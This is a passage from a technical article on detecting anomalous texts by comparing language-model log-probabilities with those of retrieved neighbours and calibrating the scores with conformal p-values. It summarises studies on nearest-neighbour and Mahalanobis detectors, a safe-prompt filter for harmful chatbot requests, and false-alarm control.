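The method calculates the same quantity for all the normal tokens together, which here is again 1.93. It then squares each text's difference from that value, so the normal text scores 0 and the foreign one 3.7. The real method adds up these squared differences over many directions. It learns the directions from normal texts alone by making those texts' scores small, with a second term that keeps the directions from shrinking to zero.

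With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight and the method goes back to comparing averages. On the articles given to the summarising model, reducing β from 0.25 to 0 lowered the average AUROC from 99.0% to 84.1%. Since only β differed between the two runs, averaging appears to have caused most of the loss.

The same loss can help when choosing neighbours. An adversarial suffix of 28 tokens at the end of a 1,000-token request makes up less than 3% of the average, so it will usually move the text's vector only slightly. The nearest neighbours are then texts like the request, and their log-probabilities show what the prompt would have scored without the suffix. A method that made the suffix prominent in the vector would detect suffixes better, but it would risk retrieving other prompts with suffixes as neighbours.

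### A detector built on safe prompts

*Trust the Typical* uses distance to block harmful requests to a chatbot. Its method, T3, embeds about 40,000 harmless prompts with three different embedding models and flags requests that fall outside the region those prompts occupy. T3 never trains on harmful examples.

T3 describes a new prompt by four numbers for each of three embedding models. For the first two, it draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour, and checks whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many it falls inside. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts being tested, and checks whether the ball contains any safe prompts and what share of them it contains. A standard anomaly detector, trained on these numbers for safe prompts,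 turns the twelve values into a score. Because the size of the ball around the new prompt depends on the other prompts being tested, the prompt's score can change from one batch to another.

The results vary widely between collections of harmful text. These are for the version with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data:

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged when 95% of harmful texts are caught |
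|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8% | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% |

The best figures probably overstate how well the method recognises harm. The safe texts were instructions to an assistant and the harmful ones came from other datasets, so an offensive tweet may have stood out because it was a tweet rather than because it was offensive. A fairer test would check whether the method can tell offensive tweets from harmless ones.

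Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which both sides came from the same source, a set of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked one as better and the other as worse. No method did noticeably better than guessing. They attribute this to the better answers, which served as the safe reference set, because these contained a good deal of toxic language and their embeddings had cosine similarities above 0.95 with those of the worse answers. This is an example of masking in a real dataset, since a profane text is not far from the reference texts when many of them are also profane. With clean reference data, T3 reached an AUROC of 98% on harmful requests disguised as study questions, so an innocent tone alone did not hide them.

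T3 reached an AUROC of about 90% with only 1,000 safe prompts. This is encouraging for anyone with a small reference set, but marking out a region of safe prompts may take fewer examples than estimating a log-probability at every point within it.

### A poor detector can still find good neighbours

None of these tests shows whether a distance measure finds texts about as hard to predict as the new one. The k-NN score's 39.3% on 4chan posts means that the posts lie close to texts in the Pile. If those texts have log-probabilities similar to those of ordinary 4chan posts, the measure is useful for regression even though it fails as a detector. One could check this by testing how well the neighbours predict the log-probabilities of fresh normal texts, as described earlier.

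The best illustration comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?* They studied three language models that fill in missing words (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and compared what the models predict with where their internal vectors lie. A model of this type processes text in 12 layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. For each layer, Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the token vectors of 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They then scored new sentences by how improbable their vectors were:

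−log density = ½ × Mahalanobis distance² + constant

They summed this over the tokens. The test sentences came in pairs, one normal and one anomalous, and a score was right if it was higher for the anomalous sentence. For comparison, they hid the word that differed and checked whether the model gave the normal word a higher probability. These are some of the results for RoBERTa, the best of the three models:

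| Type of anomaly | Example (normal / anomalous) | Right by distance | Right by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Meaning | The cats won't eat / bake the food | 84.1% | 100% |
| Common sense | Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs of committing a crime | 48.5% | 93.9% |
| Common sense | Someone who says "Checkmate" is good at chess / monopoly | 58.3% | 87.5% |

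Errors of grammar shifted RoBERTa's vectors from the third or fourth layer onwards, and errors of meaning mostly from the ninth. Offences against common sense produced no clear shift at any layer, even though the model's own predictions usually favoured the sensible word. The same was true of word order. When two nouns were swapped so that the customer had served the waitress, distance was right in 43.2% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. (The prediction test couldn't handle pairs that differ in more than one word.)

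The common-sense results are less uniform than this suggests. On sentences about impossible actions, such as a hamster lifting a backpack, distance was right 75% of the time and prediction only 45%. These datasets are also small, with 30 to 120 pairs. In BERT and XLNet, even errors of meaning produced no clear shift.

The distance doesn't flag the sentence about the accused sheriffs as unusual, which is a weakness in a detector but helps when choosing neighbours. Because the sentence's vectors look normal, its nearest neighbours should be ordinary sentences about prosecutors and crimes, whose log-probabilities give a fair expectation. The model gives "sheriffs" a low probability, so the sentence should score below that expectation and have a negative residual. Grammatical errors are riskier because they move the vectors. If the reference set contains other ungrammatical sentences, a new one's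 nearest neighbours may be among them, and its low log-probability may then look normal.

The choice of layer therefore matters. In the lower layers, rare words lay at the edge of the distribution and common words near its centre, but this effect faded towards the upper layers. Word frequency is one of the main reasons ordinary texts differ in log-probability, so vectors from the lower layers might retrieve texts of similar difficulty while being less affected by errors of meaning. The upper layers were better at separating anomalous sentences from normal ones, which is a reason to prefer them for detection but to be wary of them for retrieval.

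## How does a residual become a trustworthy anomaly score?

Whether a standardised residual of −3 justifies an alarm depends on how often ordinary texts score that low. A table of the normal distribution gives a rate, but false alarms are usually much more common than that rate implies.

### Why the normal curve misleads

Under a normal distribution, thresholds of 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations from the mean give false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues used these values. With retrieved neighbours, these thresholds fail for two reasons. A standard deviation estimated from a few neighbours is often too small by chance, which inflates the residual. Log-probabilities may also have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

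The table shows how often ordinary texts would fall below each threshold. The last row uses a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation).

| Situation | Threshold −2.33 | Threshold −3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, mean and spread known exactly | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Normal distribution, 50 neighbours | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Normal distribution, five neighbours | 5.0% | 2.4% |
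| Heavy tails, mean and spread known exactly | 1.4% | 0.64% |

With five neighbours, the stricter threshold gives 24 times as many false alarms as intended. Both errors grow as the threshold gets stricter, and detecting rare anomalies requires strict thresholds.

### Ranking against held-out texts

One can avoid assuming any distribution by ranking the new text among normal texts held back for this purpose, called the calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the following score, in which n is the number of calibration texts:

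p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score as low as the new text or lower) / (n + 1)

The conformal p-value comes from ranking the new text's score among those of n calibration texts. If the new text is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration texts, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The chance that it ranks as the most anomalous is therefore 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. Flagging every text with a p-value of 1% or less falsely flags at most 1% of normal texts on average.

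The argument holds only if the texts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration texts and the new text is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The scoring method must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration texts, so Bates and colleagues develop the score on one part of the normal data and calibrate it on the rest.

With n calibration texts, the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1). For the five dialogue neighbours from the earlier example, the lowest possible value is 1/6, or about 17%. The odd line at −3.6 gets this value, but so would a line at −2.7, barely below the lowest neighbour. A 1% threshold requires at least 99 calibration texts, and a 0.1% threshold at least 999. If only 40 lines of dialogue are on file, the other 59 texts needed for a 1% threshold have to come from other kinds of writing, and the comparison is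 no longer only with dialogue.

### Pooling the residuals

We can get enough calibration texts without widening the neighbourhoods by pooling the standardised residuals of all kinds of text. Suppose we hold back 9,999 normal texts that are neither in the reference set nor in the model's training data. For each one, we retrieve five neighbours from the reference set and compute the standardised residual. We then do the same for the new text and rank its residual among the 9,999. The p-value can be as low as 0.01%, even though each expectation still comes from five close neighbours.

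Pooling also corrects for noise in the estimated spread, because the calibration residuals contain the same noise. If log-probabilities are normally distributed within each kind of text, the 1% threshold moves from −2.33 to about −4.1 and the 0.1% threshold from −3.09 to about −7.9. The odd line of dialogue, at −7.6, would fall just short of the 0.1% threshold.

As with quantile regression, the false-alarm rate holds only on average, so some kinds of text may have far more false alarms than others. Dividing by the local spread reduces these differences but doesn't remove them, because some kinds of text have residuals with heavier tails or have worse neighbours.

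The rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a real user has only one. According to a result that Bates and colleagues cite, the false-alarm rate for a given set follows a Beta distribution when the scores are continuous:

false-alarm rate ~ Beta(m, n + 1 − m), where m is (n + 1) × threshold, rounded down

With 99 calibration texts and a 1% threshold, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 1%, but about one calibration set in seven gives a rate above 2%. With 9,999 texts, the rate is usually between 0.8% and 1.2%.

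Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for users who can't risk an unlucky calibration set. They raise the p-values so that the false-alarm rate stays within the limit at every threshold for at least 90% of calibration sets, or another share chosen in advance. With 1,000 calibration texts, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. A 1% threshold then requires about 460 calibration texts instead of 99.

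### Giving nearby texts more weight

Instead of treating all calibration texts alike, one can give more weight to those that resemble the new text. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, does this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a stated share of outcomes. An interval that covers 99% of normal log-probabilities corresponds to a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1%, because the detector can flag whatever falls outside. The weight of a calibration text at distance d is exp(−d/h), where the bandwidth h controls how quickly the weight falls. (An earlier version, *Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019), used nearest neighbours.)

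Reading the interval directly off the weighted scores can produce far too many false alarms. In an example adapted from Guan, form letters always have a residual of exactly zero, and there are 100 other kinds of text, each close to the form letters but far from the other kinds. Near any text of these other kinds, 95% of the calibration texts are form letters and 5% are of its own kind. The weighted 95% interval therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and the detector flags practically every text that isn't a form letter. Form letters make up only 16% of all texts, so with plenty of data the false-alarm rate is 84% instead of the intended 5%. Ranking a text only among its own nearest neighbours carries the same risk.

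Guan applies the local rule to every calibration text as well, each time centring the weights on that text. The method then adjusts the level of the rule until it accepts at least 95% of all the texts, including the new one. This restores the guarantee on average over all inputs for any distribution, if the texts are independent draws from the same source. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the adjusted method is a special case of ordinary conformal prediction.

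Guan also proves that coverage approaches 95% for each individual input as the amount of data grows. This requires stronger assumptions, namely that the distribution of scores changes gradually with the features, every region contains some data, and the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough that each neighbourhood keeps gaining texts.

In simulations with 1,000 calibration points, weighting reduced the average interval length from 4.26 to 3.15 when the spread varied a lot, excluding the 1% of intervals that were infinite. When the spread was constant, weighting did not shorten the intervals (3.86 against 3.81). On two datasets about comments on Facebook posts, intervals based on the standardised residual had an average length above 100 without local weighting and below 0.7 with it. Among posts where every method gave a finite interval, the averages for one dataset were 0.95 and 0.66, so a few posts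 accounted for most of the difference. The estimated spreads for those few posts were presumably far too large, which in anomaly detection would make almost any log-probability look normal.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, adapt local weighting to a problem that closely matches the one here. They look for items whose outcome is unusual given their features, such as a log-probability that is unusual given the features of the text. Their p-value is:

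p = (weight of calibration texts that score as low or lower + u × own weight) / total weight

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. The weights are centred on a point drawn at random near the new text, which makes Guan's adjustment of the level unnecessary. The p-value has the right false-alarm rate on average if normal new texts and calibration texts have the same distribution.

The randomness adds no evidence, even though it can make the p-value smaller. Suppose that only five calibration texts get any weight, that each weighs as much as the new text, and that the new text scores lowest. Its p-value is then u/6, where u is the random number, and this is below 1% only if u is below 0.06. Even the most blatant anomaly would be flagged at that threshold in only 6% of runs, and the same document could be flagged in one run but not in the next. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the p-value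 becomes u itself, which gives the right rate of false alarms but can't detect anomalies. With a very large bandwidth, it becomes the ordinary conformal p-value.

### Why no method can guarantee the rate for every text

Ideally, the false-alarm rate would be 1% for every combination of features. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why averages are not enough, using the example of a doctor who predicts how much a treatment will lower a patient's blood pressure. Predictions that are right 95% of the time on average could always be wrong for patients under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

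No useful detector can guarantee the rate for every input without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods that guarantee a given coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. When the features are continuous, the intervals from such a method have infinite expected length at almost every input. A detector could meet the guarantee by accepting every log-probability or by flagging 1% of texts at random, but neither would be useful.

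No stored text has exactly the same features as the new one, so ordinary texts with exactly those features might all have a log-probability of −9, even if slightly different texts average −3. We can rule this out only by assuming that log-probability changes gradually with the features. Nearest-neighbour regression already relies on that assumption, but the data can't prove it.

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, that the rate must hold in every group that makes up at least a given share of the population. Suppose we want at most 1% false alarms in every group that contains at least 5% of texts. An overall rate of 0.05% is enough, because a group of 5% with a false-alarm rate above 1% would push the overall rate above 5% × 1% = 0.05%. Their main theorem shows that no method can produce intervals that are essentially shorter on average than those of this crude solution.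 At 0.05%, the detector would need at least 1,999 calibration texts and would miss many more anomalies than at a 1% threshold.

Guarantees are possible for a limited number of groups chosen in advance. For example, one can calibrate patents, poems and dialogue separately, using at least 99 texts of each for a 1% threshold. The rate then holds for patents as a whole, but not for every subject within them. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats the impossibility theorem as a fundamental limit, so guaranteeing a stated rate for each individual text requires an assumption about how similar texts behave.

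### When normal texts change

All these guarantees depend on new normal texts resembling the calibration texts. If normal texts become harder to predict, more of their scores fall below a fixed threshold. For normally distributed scores, a drop in the mean of half a standard deviation raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.4%, or from 0.1% to 0.48%. More calibration texts from the earlier period would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the old threshold more precise.

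A change in the mix of texts can change the overall false-alarm rate, even if each kind of text stays the same. Suppose 10% of texts are poems, with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, and the rest are news, with a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is 1%. If the share of poems rises to half, the overall rate rises to 3%. To correct for this covariate shift, one can weight each calibration text by its kind's new frequency divided by its old one. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions such extensions both for single p-values and for testing many items at once. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, place weighted, localised and ordinary conformal prediction in a single framework, along with a version for non-exchangeable data.

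The correction requires an estimate of the new mix. Local weighting makes some of this correction automatically, because it compares a poem mainly with other poems. Wu and colleagues prove that the excess false-alarm rate is small if the ratio of new to old frequencies hardly varies within the bandwidth. Neither method can correct for a kind of text that is missing from the calibration set.

Reweighting also fails if texts with the same features become less predictable. News reports about a new government may have the same length, style and topic as older reports but contain names absent from the language model's training data. One then has to collect recent normal texts and recalibrate.

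One can notice such changes by monitoring the p-values of incoming texts. If most texts are normal and nothing has changed, the p-values should average about one half. Wu and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test that compares new texts mainly with earlier texts that have similar features. A positive result shows that the relation between features and scores has changed but doesn't identify the cause, which could be new vocabulary or many forgeries.

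Recalibrating on whatever texts arrived last week is risky for the same reason. Suppose 1% of them are anomalies that score lower than every normal text. A detector that flags only scores in the lowest 0.1% would then catch about a tenth of new anomalies of the same kind, because its threshold would fall among the scores of the anomalies already in the calibration set.

### Distance as a second signal

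We can calibrate the distance to the neighbours the same way as the residual. For each held-out text, we record the average distance to its five nearest reference texts. We then find the share of held-out texts whose average distance is at least as large as the new text's. If that share is 1% or less, we treat the new text's neighbours as far away.

| | Ordinary residual | Very negative residual |
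|---|---|---|
| **Near neighbours** | Accept as normal | Flag as an anomaly |
| **Far neighbours** | Flag as foreign, with no verdict on the residual | Flag as foreign, with no verdict on the residual |

An ordinary court report has near neighbours and an ordinary residual. An odd text can also have both if its neighbours share its oddity, or if the model trained on a copy of it. This result is therefore good evidence that a text is normal only if the reference set is clean.

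The evidence of an anomaly is strongest when a text has near neighbours and a very negative residual, as the odd line of dialogue does. The language model predicts similar texts well but not this one. The cause could still be harmless, such as a rare name or a scanning error, so a person has to check.

A Spanish recipe among English court reports is far from even its nearest neighbours. If the reports average −2.8 and the recipe scores −2.9, its residual is ordinary, but only by coincidence, because court reports provide no evidence about how predictable Spanish recipes should be. A detector that used only the residual would accept the recipe.

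Even if a Spanish recipe has a very negative residual, such as −4.5, it might still be an ordinary recipe. The residual can show that the text is foreign, but not that it is odd for a recipe. Checking whether it is odd would require adding normal Spanish recipes to the reference set and scoring the text again.

It is therefore right to withhold a verdict on the residual when the neighbours are far, or when the calibration set is too small for the p-value to justify an alarm at the chosen threshold. Local weighting produces such abstentions without a separate rule. Before Guan's adjustment, the 99% interval becomes infinite whenever the weights of the calibration texts add up to less than 99, with an exact match counting as 1. This is the earlier minimum of 99 texts, applied to their total weight instead of their number. Guan notes that a small bandwidth makes the method more sensitive to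 poorly represented inputs, which may or may not be desirable, depending on the task. In one simulation with a 95% target, the smallest bandwidth made 29% of the intervals infinite, and one about eight times as large made 3% infinite.

Using two signals can also raise the false-alarm rate, to as much as 2% if each has a 1% threshold. Setting each threshold at 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%, but raises the minimum number of calibration texts from 99 to 199. The distance signal also depends on how distance is measured, and some measures may place a foreign text close to normal ones.

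### Combining perplexity with distance

The best-known study of the two signals together is *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). It used one model trained to summarise BBC news and another trained to translate English into French. Perplexity again refers to the model's output, not its input.

Ren and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the average vectors of 10,000 training texts and measured the Mahalanobis distance of new ones. Their improved score subtracts the distance to a broad background collection of web text:

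relative distance = distance to normal texts − distance to background texts

A text that is unusual by any standard is far from both collections, so the subtraction serves a similar purpose to the residual. The next table gives AUROCs for recognising foreign inputs from the summaries. Hofmann and colleagues used the same summarising model, and the table includes the individual results behind their averages given earlier.

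| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other newspapers | Reddit stories | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Ren and colleagues | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues | 41.7% | 52.9% | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis, Ren and colleagues | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mahalanobis, Hofmann and colleagues | 62.7% | 87.4% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Relative distance, Ren and colleagues | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

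Perplexity was worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles in both studies. A common failure that helps explain this was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a useless stock phrase that the model probably gave a high probability. The two studies got different results for how well Mahalanobis distance recognises these articles, so the 94.4% may depend on details of the setup.

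Ren and colleagues then used the signals to decide which outputs were good enough to show to a user. They report that perplexity alone is a reasonable guide to quality when the inputs resemble the training data, but that combining it with their distance score works much better when the inputs have shifted. This is encouraging for combining a residual with a distance score, but they were predicting the quality of a model's output, and they didn't correct the perplexity for what one would expect of similar texts. Hofmann and colleagues test each score separately, so their comparison doesn't show whether combining them still helps with newer distance scores.

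Combining signals helps only if they fail on different texts. In translation, perplexity had an AUROC of 36.3% on medical texts, while relative distance, measured on the inputs, reached 84.0%. On legal texts, perplexity had 39.2% and relative distance 38.9%, so combining them would have failed too. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, which may be why neither signal marked them as unfamiliar.

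### A thousand false alarms for ten anomalies

Even with a calibrated score, most alarms are false when anomalies are rare. If 10 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms are real even if the detector catches all 10 anomalies.

A stricter threshold helps, but it misses more anomalies. For illustration, suppose that the standardised residuals of normal texts follow a normal distribution and that those of anomalies have the same spread but lie four standard deviations lower on average:

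| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Anomalies caught | Share of alarms that are real | Calibration texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.2 | 7.6% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6.1 | 38% | 9,999 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also limit the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of all N inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q × r/N, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is at most q on average.

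Conformal p-values share a calibration set, so they are not independent, and an unlucky set affects all of them. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works for ordinary conformal p-values. The localised p-values of Wu and colleagues need an extra step that removes some of the flagged texts, and the guarantee also requires that the mix of texts hasn't changed.

Other ways of combining p-values do fail. Fisher's method, for example, adds their logarithms to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues show that, with large samples and three times as many new texts as calibration texts, the test raises a false alarm for 20.5% of normal batches instead of the intended 5%.

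The minimum p-value is a serious obstacle here. To flag ten of 100,000 inputs with at most 10% false alarms, the procedure needs p-values no larger than 0.00001 (0.1 × 10/100,000). P-values that small require at least 99,999 calibration texts, about as many as the inputs to check.

With only 999 calibration texts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and about 100 normal texts and most of the anomalies would tie there. Sorting the tied texts by standardised residual would put the most extreme ones first. This order has no statistical guarantee, but a reviewer with time for 20 documents would probably find more anomalies by reading from the top than by picking 20 of the tied texts at random.
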